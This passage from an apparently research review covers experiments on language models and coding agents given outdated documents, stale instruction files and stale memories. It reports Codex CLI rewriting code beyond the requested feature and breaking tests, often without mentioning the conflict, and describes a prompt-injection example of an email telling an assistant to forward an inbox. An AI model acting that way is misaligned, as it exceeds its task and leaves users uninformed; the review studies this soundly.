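Another part of the prediction is that upkeep fails first where nobody is responsible for the text, but the repository studies offer little evidence on this. The closest evidence comes from Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, who counted the people who had contributed to each company repository's AI files. Repositories with only basic instructions or settings averaged between 1.0 and 1.5 contributors, while those with agent definitions, commands or skills averaged 3.4.

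A basic instruction file at these companies is therefore usually the work of one person. Mary Kay's packaging system similarly had one champion, and it fell out of use after he left. But a contributor does not necessarily have a duty to keep a file correct, and the researchers did not compare the number of contributors with the accuracy of the text. A larger set of files will also tend to attract more contributors, whether or not anyone is responsible for it. GitHub lets a project name reviewers for changes to a particular file, so a better test would compare how quickly stale claims disappear from files with and without a named reviewer.

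All of these rates come from files stored alongside the code they describe. They do not measure how often a company's policy pages, manuals or support articles go out of date, or how many of those documents have an owner. It would be unsafe to assume that the rates are similar, because a shop manager who shortens the return period does not do it through a commit, where someone might correct the policy page at the same time.

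## Experiments that give models outdated documents

A stale document does harm only if a model relies on it. The repository studies examined instruction files, not the agents that read them, so they could not test the prediction's third claim, that a system given stale knowledge uses it without noticing. Researchers can test this claim by giving a model an outdated document and checking whether its answer changes.

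In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) gave models outdated documents on 317 reversals, cases in which official sources once supported one answer and now support another. The reversals cover medicine (87), law (100), software (60) and platform policy (70). For example, doctors used to give beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack, even to patients whose hearts still pumped normally, but later guidance moved away from this. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, a four-decade doctrine under which judges deferred to federal agencies. Each outdated document reflected what an official source had really recommended, so none had to be forged.

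### Counting only the answers that a document spoiled

A model that answers wrongly after reading an outdated document might have given the same wrong answer without it. Ahmed and colleagues therefore asked every question first with no document, and counted only the questions that the model got right on its own. For a model *m*, call this set $E_m$. Let $q_i$ be a question, $d_i$ its outdated document, $y_i^*$ the current answer and $\hat{y}_m(q_i, d_i)$ the model's answer after reading the document. The poisoning rate is

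$$P_m = \frac{1}{|E_m|} \sum_{i \in E_m} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_m(q_i, d_i) \neq y_i^*\right]$$

The term in the sum equals 1 when the new answer differs from the current one and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model gets 6 of 10 questions right on its own. After reading outdated documents, it gets only 2 of those 6 right and still misses the other 4. The poisoning rate is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong, here 4 of 6, or 67 percent. Accuracy on all ten questions falls by only 40 points, from 60 to 20 percent, because it also counts the four questions the model already got wrong. In the actual study, Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, got 64 of the 87 medical questions right on its own, then got 58 of those 64 wrong after reading outdated documents, a poisoning rate of 91 percent.

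Comparisons between models are only approximate because each model has its own set of eligible questions. A stronger model's set will include harder questions that a weaker model's set leaves out. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades matched human graders' on 185 of 200 answers.

### How often models gave up a correct answer

Each document was a single sentence containing a year and a recommended practice. The neutral prompt presented this sentence as retrieved documentation, followed by the question. The stronger prompt added an instruction to follow the documentation wherever it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge.

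On medical questions with the neutral wording, Llama-3.1-8B lost 30 percent of its correct answers (16 of 53), and Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, lost 37 percent (19 of 51). Instructing the models to follow the document raised these rates to 66 and 75 percent. Each model lost 19 more correct answers and regained none of those it had lost with the neutral wording.

A model that obeys an instruction to follow a document has not exactly made a mistake, so the neutral results are better evidence of poor judgment. But a company that grounds an agent in its own documents will often want something like the stronger instruction, because otherwise the model may answer from its training instead of the company's policies. The table gives the results with that instruction for all four subjects.

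| Subject | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 76% (39 of 51) | 85% (47 of 55) | 66% (37 of 56) | 91% (58 of 64) |
| Law | 62% (34 of 55) | 61% (33 of 54) | 20% (12 of 60) | 35% (26 of 75) |
| Software | 35% (17 of 48) | 25% (12 of 48) | 29% (11 of 38) | 17% (7 of 42) |
| Platform policy | 54% (20 of 37) | 41% (16 of 39) | 42% (20 of 48) | 41% (21 of 51) |

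The larger models were not consistently safer. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model from OpenAI, answered 83 medical questions correctly on its own but got 74 of them (89 percent) wrong when given an outdated document. It lost fewer correct answers in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15), although these samples are too small for precise rates. The GPT-5.5 figures probably come from the stronger prompt wording, which was the study's standard. If so, they show that knowing the right answer gives a model little protection when the prompt favours the document.

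To test whether extra text alone might confuse a model, Ahmed and colleagues gave six open models the current document for each medical question, again with the instruction to follow it. No model lost a correct answer, and the models corrected 97 to 100 percent of their wrong answers. They used the documents very well, but their readiness to accept them also made the outdated ones harmful.

### Doubting a document and following it anyway

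In a separate test, two of the models labelled each medical recommendation as current, superseded or uncertain, given its date and the date of the question. Qwen2.5-7B labelled 76 of the 87 outdated recommendations uncertain and only one superseded. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current recommendations.

Neither model could reliably identify stale text, and both usually gave wrong answers even when they had labelled the text as doubtful. When told to follow the document, Llama answered wrongly on 35 of the 53 outdated recommendations that it had labelled superseded and whose questions it could answer unaided. Qwen failed on 36 of the 49 that it had labelled uncertain. The labels and the answers came from separate prompts, so a model that had just written "superseded" might have answered more carefully. Still, the result complicates the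 third claim, because a system can label stale knowledge as doubtful and use it anyway.

### The same document on two different dates

An outdated document and a current one recommend different things, so a model might favour one of them for reasons unrelated to time. Ahmed and colleagues controlled for this in a test with 50 reversals of advice for which official sources show when the old advice stopped applying. The model always saw the old document, the question and two possible answers. Only the stated date of the question changed, falling either before or after the old advice stopped applying. A model that considers whether advice still applies should switch from the old answer to the new one when given the later date.

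If $R_m(1)$ is the share of old answers while the advice is valid and $R_m(0)$ the share after it has lapsed, the gap between them is

$$G_m = R_m(1) - R_m(0)$$

A model that always picks the old answer has a gap of 0, and one that switches every time has a gap of 1. The researchers tried three prompts. One gave only the dates, one added a sentence on when the advice stopped applying, and one put that limit in a small table.

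| Model | Dates only | Limit in a sentence | Limit in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two large models made 6 and 7 correct switches out of 50 with dates alone, and between 47 and 50 with an explicit limit.

The dates-only result is less serious than it looks, because the prompt doesn't show whether a 2012 guideline is still valid in 2020. The model would have to have learned in training when the advice changed. When the prompt states an explicit limit, the model only has to compare two dates, which large models do almost perfectly.

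This is encouraging for anyone maintaining a document collection, because marking a page as expired takes less effort than rewriting it. But the expiry date can itself be missing or wrong, and somebody first has to learn that the policy has changed. At the Boston hospital, the people responsible for the amiodarone rule never heard about the new drug code.

### What happens inside the model

The study also looked for the part of the computation that makes an explicit limit work. At each of its layers, a language model has a list of numbers for every word or word fragment in the prompt. The researchers ran a model on two prompts that differed only in the date of the question. They copied the numbers at the date's position from one run into the other and measured how much the model's preference between the two answers changed.

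In Qwen2.5-72B, copying the numbers at the position of the date that differed between the two prompts moved the model's scores for possible next words by 23.08 logits, the units of those scores. Changing the date in the prompt itself moves them by 23.07. Copying the numbers at the position of the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, moved them by only 0.04. The researchers copied the numbers at the first layer, where they represent little besides the date itself, so the effect is close to that of retyping the date.

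The date's influence reaches the position where the model produces its answer only gradually, and in Qwen about 80 percent of it has arrived by layer 63. Most of the early transfer happens through attention, the mechanism that carries information from one position in the prompt to another. The researchers identified the attention heads, the separate units within this mechanism, that seemed to matter on ten questions and tested them on ten others. Eight of ten heads in Qwen and seven of fifteen in Llama-3.1-70B still had a clear effect.

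The same heads also contributed when the models compared ordinary dates or decided whether a number passed a threshold, so the models seem to handle expired advice with a general ability to compare two values. That would explain why they need the prompt to supply both. However, the evidence is limited to two models from 2024 and at most 20 questions for each, which the researchers chose because the model already switched answers as expected. The models also picked between two given answers instead of writing their own.

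### Ranking by date and filtering by validity

Another approach is to keep outdated text out of the prompt. Ahmed and colleagues built a search index with one current and two outdated documents for each question. Their re-ranker took the four closest matches and ranked them by this score:

$$\frac{\text{similarity} + \text{recency}}{2} + \frac{\text{supersession}}{10}$$

Similarity measures how close the document is in meaning to the question. Recency is the document's year, rescaled so that the oldest is 0 and the newest is 1. Supersession is 1 if the text contains explicit language about one recommendation replacing another, and 0 otherwise.

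The re-ranker lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 points in medicine and law compared with plain similarity search. The largest drop was for Qwen2.5-7B in law, from 64 to 54 percent. All four rates stayed above 50 percent. The improvement almost disappeared when the documents had no dates, and when the dates were wrong, the re-ranker never chose the current document.

The small score advantage for newer documents may explain part of the modest gain. If an index spans 30 years, a document that is three years newer gets an extra 0.5 × 3/30, or 0.05. An older document cancels this advantage if its similarity score is only 0.10 higher.

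A newer document is not necessarily the valid one. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) points out that a rule can take effect on a different date from its publication, so a replacement may have an earlier date than the text it replaces. The paper therefore treats supersession as a strict condition rather than a preference for recent text. *TimelyRAG* (2026) ranks clauses by whether the date in question falls within the period when each clause applies.

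In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) measured how strictly filtering German statutes by date affects models' answers. One question involves a tenant who, in February 2025, objects to an eviction by email. Before 1 January 2025 the objection needed a handwritten signature, but since then an email has been enough. On 115 questions about recent amendments, ChatGPT-5.1 with web search reached the right conclusion 47 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so 63 percent of the time. When software first removed every version of the law not in force on the date of the case, both models scored between 83 and 87 percent.

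Many of these questions have only two possible outcomes, so 47 percent is no better than guessing. The filtered system also used a curated collection of statutes that the web searches did not, which probably accounts for some of its advantage. But accuracy fell substantially when Prior and colleagues removed the date filter and kept the collection.

They also tested the opposite error, applying new law to old events. For events governed by earlier versions of a statute, models with web search scored at least 20 points lower on cases from before late 2014 than on later ones, apparently because searches favour current text. Similarly, a shop customer who bought her coat before the return period changed may still have 30 days, so deleting the old page would remove the right answer to her question.

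### Old and new text side by side

Most of the poisoning tests gave the model one document and no other evidence to compare it with. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models old medical recommendations together with evidence from the updated guidelines, covering 1,709 revisions in total. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the study, recognized 98.0 percent of the revisions and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6 percent of cases, but fully incorporated only 77.9 percent of the revisions.

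Retained outdated advice accounts for only a small part of such shortfalls. Zeng and colleagues looked most closely at Qwen3-4B, a small model. In that model, 41.5 percent of answers failed to incorporate the revision fully, but only 5.9 percent kept outdated content. More often, an answer left out a condition or misjudged how strongly the guideline recommended something. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced the share of answers with outdated content to 4.3 percent. A language model did most of the grading, and two clinicians who checked 300 answers graded slightly more strictly.

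*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that old text may lower accuracy only modestly when models have the new text too. In a controlled test, GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8 percent of 144 questions correctly when given only pages with the right answer. Adding outdated pages lowered accuracy by 6.3 points. Mixing in pages that answered a similar but different question, such as one about the United States instead of the whole world, increased the loss to 15.3 points. Adding false and misleadingly redated pages with their sources hidden increased the loss to 36.8 points.

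Swapping the timestamps of current and outdated pages cost 7.3 points, so here the model was using dates. This fits with the small effect of dates in the poisoning study. Given two conflicting pages, a model can use their dates to choose the newer one, but the date on a single page does not show whether a newer page exists. An owner who publishes a dated new version therefore gets much of the benefit even if nobody deletes the old one, provided that the search returns both. (An agent's own store of memories can also hold conflicting versions of a fact, often with less helpful labels.)

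### Models that can search for themselves

None of the models in the poisoning study could look for a second source. Search might solve this problem by letting a model check a document it doubts. Hu and colleagues asked models with live web search the same 144 questions about fast-changing facts. GPT-5.4 improved from 48.6 to 70.1 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 64.6 percent overall and 56.2 percent on the hardest group.

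In 88.9 percent of the GPT-5.4 failures the researchers reviewed, and in all of Gemini's, the model still failed when they made sure its input contained the necessary evidence, so finding the right page was not the main difficulty. Bad queries or missing pages contributed to about a quarter of the failures. These figures come from unusually hard questions, many of which the writers had revised until leading models failed. About three-quarters of the errors in the answer key were answers that had since changed.

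A newer model did much better. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on 225 facts that changed after its training. Luna judged 55.7 percent of claims correctly without search, little better than chance, and 97.5 percent with search. It also answered 93.5 percent of open questions correctly with search. Luna is the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models, so the larger ones may do better.

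The remaining failures often began when Luna answered from the short extracts in the search results without opening a page, which it did in 53.6 percent of its searches. For example, the researchers asked in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March, but Luna searched once, received 18 results, opened none and answered yes, citing an old article on the company's own site.

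Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six open-model setups identical search results. Answers were stale 6.4 percent of the time when a model opened no page and 1.3 percent when it cited a page it had opened. This comparison alone doesn't show that opening pages prevents errors, because the weakest model also opened the fewest pages. A more convincing test used 50 claims that named an athlete's former club. Gemma-4-31b, an open model from Google, accepted 14 of the 50 when it had to search and none when the researchers put the athlete's current page in the prompt. The much smaller qwen3-8b went from 16 errors in 49 to 8 in 49, so a weak model can still accept an outdated claim when given the current page.

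Search helps less in medicine, at least with older models. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, tested models on 721 questions about guidelines that had changed, and found that search tools altered accuracy by −3 to +14 percent.

A search can also return an old copy of a page that its owner has corrected. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, changed pages on their own websites and found that the search services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could keep answering from stored copies for 30 minutes to more than a day. The answers did not show how old the copy was. If a shop shortened its 30-day return period in the morning and updated its website at once, an agent might still promise 30 days that afternoon.

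Luna's results show that search can make up for a model's outdated knowledge of public facts, which other websites usually report. A company's internal rules may be written on only one page, and if that page is stale, a web search will not find a better one. The poisoning rate does not cover this case either, because it counts only questions that the model can answer unaided, which excludes questions about things like a shop's return period. The closest evidence is the test with current documents, in which the models gave the document's answer to 97 to 100 percent of the questions they had got wrong without it. Nothing in the prompt proved that those documents were current, so the models would probably repeat a stale page about a private matter just as readily.

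## Experiments in which coding agents follow outdated instructions

A coding agent can compare an instruction file with the code, because both are in the same project and the agent usually reads some of the code before writing anything. If the two disagree, the agent has both versions and must act on one of them. A model that reads a stale page about a shop's return period has nothing to compare it with.

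### One task from instruction file to finished code

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with an instruction file that contradicts the existing code. Each project also has three to eight working modules, passing tests and a request for a new feature. Writing the feature requires four or five choices, such as how to store amounts of money or how to signal an error. For each choice, the existing code uses one convention throughout and the file prescribes another.

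One of these choices is how a program reports what it is doing. Python's print function simply writes a message to the screen. Its logging library also records how serious the message is and can send it to a file. With Claude Code, a typical run goes like this:

1. Claude Code loads the project's CLAUDE.md, which includes the line "Report warnings and status messages with print()."
2. The user's prompt describes what the new feature should do and doesn't mention conventions.
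3. The agent opens existing modules to see how the program works. One of them, inventory.py, uses the logging library to record each delivery.
4. The agent writes the new feature with print.
5. In its final reply, the agent points out that the existing code uses logging although CLAUDE.md prescribes print.

The finished program works and passes its tests, but it now reports old events one way and new events another, so anyone who looks for the new messages in the log will not find them.

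### What the agents did with the conflict

Xu and Wu tested two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex CLI running GPT-6 Sol. Each agent did every project twice with the files as described and twice with one extra sentence of instruction, for 320 runs in all. Without the extra sentence, the agents followed the file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1 percent) and the code in 4.2 percent. The rest matched neither. Each pair of conventions appeared both ways round, so a general preference, such as for logging over print, cannot explain the result. The main exceptions were choices about money and configuration settings, where Claude Code followed the file less than half the time.

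Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs, and in those runs 86.2 percent of its choices still followed the file. This counts against the claim that a system uses stale knowledge without noticing. Pointing out the conflict still has some value, because the user can then correct the file. But one reply listed four existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", which would more likely prompt a user to change the code than the file.

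Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 replies. In 20 runs it also rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. The original tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one project, the agent replaced a defined set of column types, called Column, with plain text strings, and the tests could no longer find Column. These failures show that the agent changed parts that other programs might rely on, when the user had only asked for a new feature. They don't prove that the program stopped working, because the agent may have updated everything that used the old code.

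Nothing in the prompt showed which source was newer. The project would have looked much the same if the team had just decided to switch to print and had not yet changed its old modules. The 90.1 percent figure therefore measures which source agents favour in a conflict, and is weaker evidence that they cannot recognize a stale rule.

### An earlier study with a written standard

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, had already found the same preference. They wrote ten engineering rules in a file called STYLE.md and made the existing code contradict either four or all ten of them. In 39 trials with four combinations of model and agent software, the agents followed the document wherever the two conflicted, even when it prescribed the worse practice. For example, they stored money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, although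 the existing code counted whole cents.

Mohammadi and colleagues then measured how much harm a bad standard does. The existing code always used the better practice, and only the written standard varied. Each condition had ten trials of twelve tasks.

| Written standard | Decisions scored | Better practice chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the code | 1,125 | 100% |
| None | 1,065 | 33% |
| Prescribes the worse practice | 1,195 | 0% |

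They conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than leaving it in place. But the table also shows that a correct rule is better than none. With no standard, agents picked up the convention from the code only a third of the time. A correct rule raised that rate by 67 points, and a stale one lowered it by 33.

Most real files will contain a mixture. If a share *q* of the rules is stale and the rest are correct, agents should choose the better practice in a share 1 − *q* of decisions. Keeping the whole file is then better than deleting it as long as

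$$1 - q > 0.33$$

that is, as long as less than about two-thirds of the rules are stale. Deleting a file because of a few stale lines would therefore do more harm than good, although deleting just those lines would help. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, and one wrong rule about money could easily outweigh many correct rules about log messages.

### Why a written rule outweighs the code

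Xu and Wu attribute the preference to the way the two sources reach the model. Claude Code puts the instruction file in a message from the user and prefaces it with a note that these instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior". The code arrives later, as tool output, when the agent opens a file. Developers train models to give tool output less authority than instructions.

The training is a protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to read the latest email. The email contains a line telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Wallace and colleagues trained a model to respond as if it had never seen such a line. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use a newer ranking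 with four levels: system, developer, user and tool. They express it as a rule that narrows down the acceptable responses one level at a time. Suppose *A* is the set of responses that the higher levels still allow, and *L* is the set that satisfies the next level down. The set allowed after that level is then

$$A' = \begin{cases} A \cap L & \text{when } A \text{ and } L \text{ overlap} \\ A & \text{when they do not} \end{cases}$$

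In the example above, the instruction file requires new code to use print. If the model treats the existing modules as a request for logging, it cannot satisfy both, so it ignores the modules' request, which ranks lower. Ignoring the lower-ranked request is correct for the planted email, but not when the instruction file's convention is stale.

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for the first half of this explanation. It gave nine models conflicting instructions from different places, and those in project files prevailed over those in descriptions of tools and skills. However, it tested tools' descriptions rather than their output, so it did not compare instruction files with code.

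The results also fit a simpler explanation, which is that agents may prefer an explicit rule to one implied by example, such as a line of code that uses logging. Two details of the study by Mohammadi and colleagues suggest this. When there was no written standard to compete with the code, agents still followed the code only a third of the time. The tasks also told agents to reread STYLE.md, so its text probably reached the model as tool output, just as the code did, and agents still followed it every time, though the instruction to read it may have lent it authority. Mohammadi and colleagues leave the cause open. A direct test would put the same rule in CLAUDE.md in some runs and in an ordinary document that the agent finds for itself in others.

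### A sentence that gives the code precedence

Xu and Wu put the extra sentence in the user's own instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. It told the agent to follow the conventions of the existing code wherever code and documentation disagree, and to list every disagreement in its final reply. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 percent overall, from 7.5 to 94.4 percent for Claude Code, and from 0.8 to 88.3 percent for Codex CLI. Codex CLI stopped rewriting old code, and the tests passed in all 160 runs.

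Both agents also reported the conflicts they found in every run, and Codex CLI went from doing so in 2 of 80 runs to all 80. The reports may be the more useful half of the remedy, since they give a maintainer a list of lines to check, whichever source is wrong. Xu and Wu always used the two halves together, so we can't tell whether asking for reports alone would have stopped the rewriting.

The precedence sentence worked so well partly because the file was the outdated source in all 40 projects. In other projects the file is right and the code needs to change, as with the team that banned the MUI library while still removing it from its own code. An agent given the sentence would probably treat the remaining uses as the project's convention and add another. In the trials where Mohammadi and colleagues paired a sound standard with poor code, the agents rightly followed the standard, but doing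 so would have violated the precedence sentence. Neither group tested the sentence in this situation.

The sentence almost exactly reverses the agents' choices, so it helps only if the file is outdated in more than about half of all conflicts. For rules about which parts of a program may use which others, the evidence suggests that the file is usually not the outdated source. When Ghimire and Damian found code that broke such a rule, the code had usually broken it since the day someone wrote the rule, so the rule had not gone stale. Some of these rules may be plans that a team has abandoned, but a user whose projects contain many rules of this kind should be wary of a blanket preference for code.

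Xu and Wu suggest that developers train models to separate rules, such as "Run the tests before you commit", from descriptions that a model can check against the code. The ban on MUI fits neither group well, because it is a rule that the code can contradict. A team could address this by stating in the file that the ban applies to new code and that the old uses are being phased out. An agent would then have a reason not to copy the old uses, though it would still have to reconcile that statement with the precedence sentence.

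### Stale commands and paths

An outdated convention produces code that runs, so the agent gets no sign that anything is wrong. An outdated path or command should fail when the agent tries it. Mehtiyev and colleagues tested this with the three stale lines they found in public repositories. Across 732 runs, two Claude models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, fixed bugs with each line left stale, corrected or deleted. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

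| What the line gives | Left stale | Corrected | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command for running tests | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| The location of some code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents never used the third line because no task needed the file it named. They fixed the bug in nearly every run, whatever the state of the line, so success rates alone would have shown no harm.

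The test command named a folder that no longer existed, so the testing program found no tests and stopped with an error. The error was easy to miss because the agents had passed the output through a second command that shows only part of the text. The second command succeeded, so the system reported success for the whole operation. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check of its repair ran no tests. The failure of the Boston hospital's amiodarone alert had been just as easy to miss, but the agents recovered much faster than the hospital, usually within about two more steps.

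Sonnet averaged 7.8 tool calls per run with the stale command and 5.8 with the corrected one. With the line deleted, it again averaged 7.8, because it had to work out how to run the tests. The drop to 5.8 was the only clear difference in effort, and it came from an exploratory analysis of one model. The result suggests that the advice to delete outdated text works less well for commands that every task needs.

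None of the 732 runs corrected an instruction file. Of the 133 runs that used a stale path, only 21 mentioned the problem in the final reply. The user had asked for a bug fix, so the agent reasonably left the documentation alone, but the next session will start with the same outdated instruction.

### Whether accurate instruction files help

The harm a stale file does depends partly on what the team would lose by having no file. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written instruction files. Those files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and raised costs by up to 19 percent. Files the agents generated themselves lowered the success rate by 2 points, which could also be chance, and raised costs by 23 percent.

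The agents followed the instructions in the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Following the instructions also led them to run more tests and read more code, which cost money but didn't help them solve more tasks.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* also found no measurable effect on success. Claude Code solved its task in 24 of 45 runs without an instruction file and 25 of 45 with one, while Codex solved its task in 30 of 51 runs without a file and 29 of 51 with one. The study was so small that it would have missed a true improvement of 30 percentage points more than 40 percent of the time. One line did seem to help in a repository where the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. With a warning about the run time, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and the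 average time fell by about ten minutes.

Two other studies are more favourable to instruction files. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex recreate 124 small code changes and found that an instruction file cut the median time from 99 to 70 seconds. They checked 50 results for obvious failures but did not test whether the code was correct. Their findings may differ from those of Gloaguen and colleagues because they included only changes of up to 100 lines.

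In *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, Shepard and Albrecht (2026) improved guides for coding agents by having a model try to fix invented bugs using a guide, then revising the guide wherever it had failed. On a standard set of real bugs, the agent solved 25.5 percent with no guide, 28.3 percent with the original guide and 33.0 percent with the revised one. The agent submitted usable patches more often, but the share of those patches that were correct hardly changed. The agent used a small model that could read only a limited amount of text at a time, so a stronger agent might gain less.

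In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code passed the tests in every run while following the outdated conventions in most of its choices. Tests of a program's behaviour usually don't show whether new code matches the old, so studies that count solved tasks will miss much of the benefit of a correct convention and much of the harm from an outdated one.

*Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) helps to explain why the benefits are uneven. In its experiments, a description improved an agent's work only when it supplied an intention or requirement that the code did not show. A description of a readable 423-line source file added nothing, because the agent could read the code. The most useful lines are therefore hard to maintain, because an agent cannot check them against the code. In an invented example, an instruction file says that prices must include tax because the shop's main customer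 requires it. If the customer drops the requirement, no line of code will contradict the file, and the precedence sentence will have no conflict to resolve.

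## Experiments on agents whose stored memories have gone stale

An outdated rule can stay in an instruction file for months because nothing the agent reads contradicts it. An agent with a memory is more likely to learn of a change, since the user may mention it and the agent can store it. But if the agent adds the new fact without removing the old one, its memory holds both, and a later search can return either.

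### Why search cannot pick the cyclist's current team

Suppose an agent stores the sentence "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and, some time later, "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". Both are cycling teams. A user then asks which team Sagan rides for now. A typical memory system ranks its stored sentences by vector similarity, as in RAG, using the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and each sentence's vector *d*:

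$$\text{similarity}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

Both sentences name Sagan and concern his team. They differ only in the team's name, which the question can't contain because it is what the user wants to know. The formula has no term for time, so the two scores are nearly equal, and incidental details of wording decide which sentence comes first.

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) shows that an agent can't reliably catch a conflict when a new statement arrives by measuring how closely it resembles the stored fact. Statements that contradicted a stored fact had an average similarity to it of 0.81, while statements that repeated it averaged 0.80. The averages are so close because a contradiction may change only one word, such as a port number from 8000 to 8080, while rephrasing a sentence can change most of its words. No similarity cut-off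 identified the repeats with more than 67 percent precision. The test had only 98 pairs, and Yadav is promoting his own memory system, but the reasoning about word changes doesn't depend on either.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured the effect on 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as an athlete's team or a politician's office. The facts and their dates come from Wikidata, a public database, so none of the systems tested influenced which version counted as current. Murshed used 424 of the facts for tuning and 468 for the results. Plain vector search ranked a stale version first for 53.0 percent of questions and the current one first for 46.4 percent. The average fact had about two versions, so picking one at random would do roughly as well.

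### Why a better top result can produce worse answers

The obvious repair is to sort by date. Murshed took the two closest results for each question and put the newer one first, which raised the share of top results that were current to 92.5 percent. The share was only 53.3 percent for facts with three or more versions, because the current version was often not among the two results.

Users see a model's answer, however, and the model reads more than the top result, so Murshed gave two models, Qwen2.5-14B and the larger GLM-4.6, the top five results for each question. Sorting by date raised GLM's accuracy from 61.1 to 67.7 percent but lowered Qwen's from 55.8 to 32.9 percent.

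Sorting by date reorders the sentences but leaves the old ones in the prompt. The prompt listed the top result first, farthest from the question, so moving the current version up left the old one closer to the question, and Qwen tended to repeat whichever version came last. Murshed confirmed this with hand-built prompts. Qwen answered 99.1 percent of questions correctly from the current statement alone, 85.0 percent with an old version placed before it, and only 31.4 percent with the old version placed after it. Reversing the order of the date-sorted results raised Qwen's accuracy from 32.9 to 70.3 percent.

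Order affected GLM much less, but the old version still lowered its accuracy from 98.7 percent to 63.7 or 59.2 percent, depending on the order.

### Contamination

Murshed calls a set of results contaminated if it contains both a current and a stale version of the fact in question. The contamination rate for the top five results is

$$\frac{\text{questions whose top five results include both versions}}{\text{all questions}}$$

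Two of the methods he tested show why this matters. Both find the person named in the question and rank the newest statement about that person first, so their top results match on all 468 questions. One method keeps every old statement in the store, while the other overwrites old statements with new ones. The last two rows of the table compare them.

| Method | Current version first | Contamination | Qwen correct | GLM correct | Qwen correct, years shown |
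|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vector search | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% |
| Sorted by date | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% |
| Name matching, old versions kept | 98.9% | 99.8% | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% |
| Name matching, old versions overwritten | 98.9% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% |

The last two methods are equal when judged by their top results, but Qwen's accuracy differs by 65.6 points between them. Murshed compared seven methods in pairs for each of the two models, making 42 comparisons. Ranking by top result put the worse method ahead in 13 of them, while ranking by contamination did so in 2 and left 8 tied. Some of the 13 involve the method that keeps every version, which he included only as a control. Excluding that method and near-ties leaves 24 comparisons, and the worse method came out ahead in 3 of these when ranked by top result and in none when ranked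 by contamination.

Contamination is a poor measure by itself because a system that returns only the old version scores zero, the best possible score. It has to be read alongside the share of results that include the current version.

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) found the same effect independently in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*. They gave models four numbered statements, one of which was the newest version of the fact being asked about. When the other three were unrelated, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the old version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8 percent for Qwen3-14B, and in every new error the model gave the old value.

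The prompt included the rule that higher-numbered statements replace lower ones, so both models had enough information to choose correctly. But the test's updates are fictional. One replaces Pierre Beaumarchais with Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a model may have answered Beaumarchais from its own knowledge. This kind of error is less likely in StaleBench, where the facts are real and the two models could give few of the current answers unaided (8.8 and 24.4 percent).

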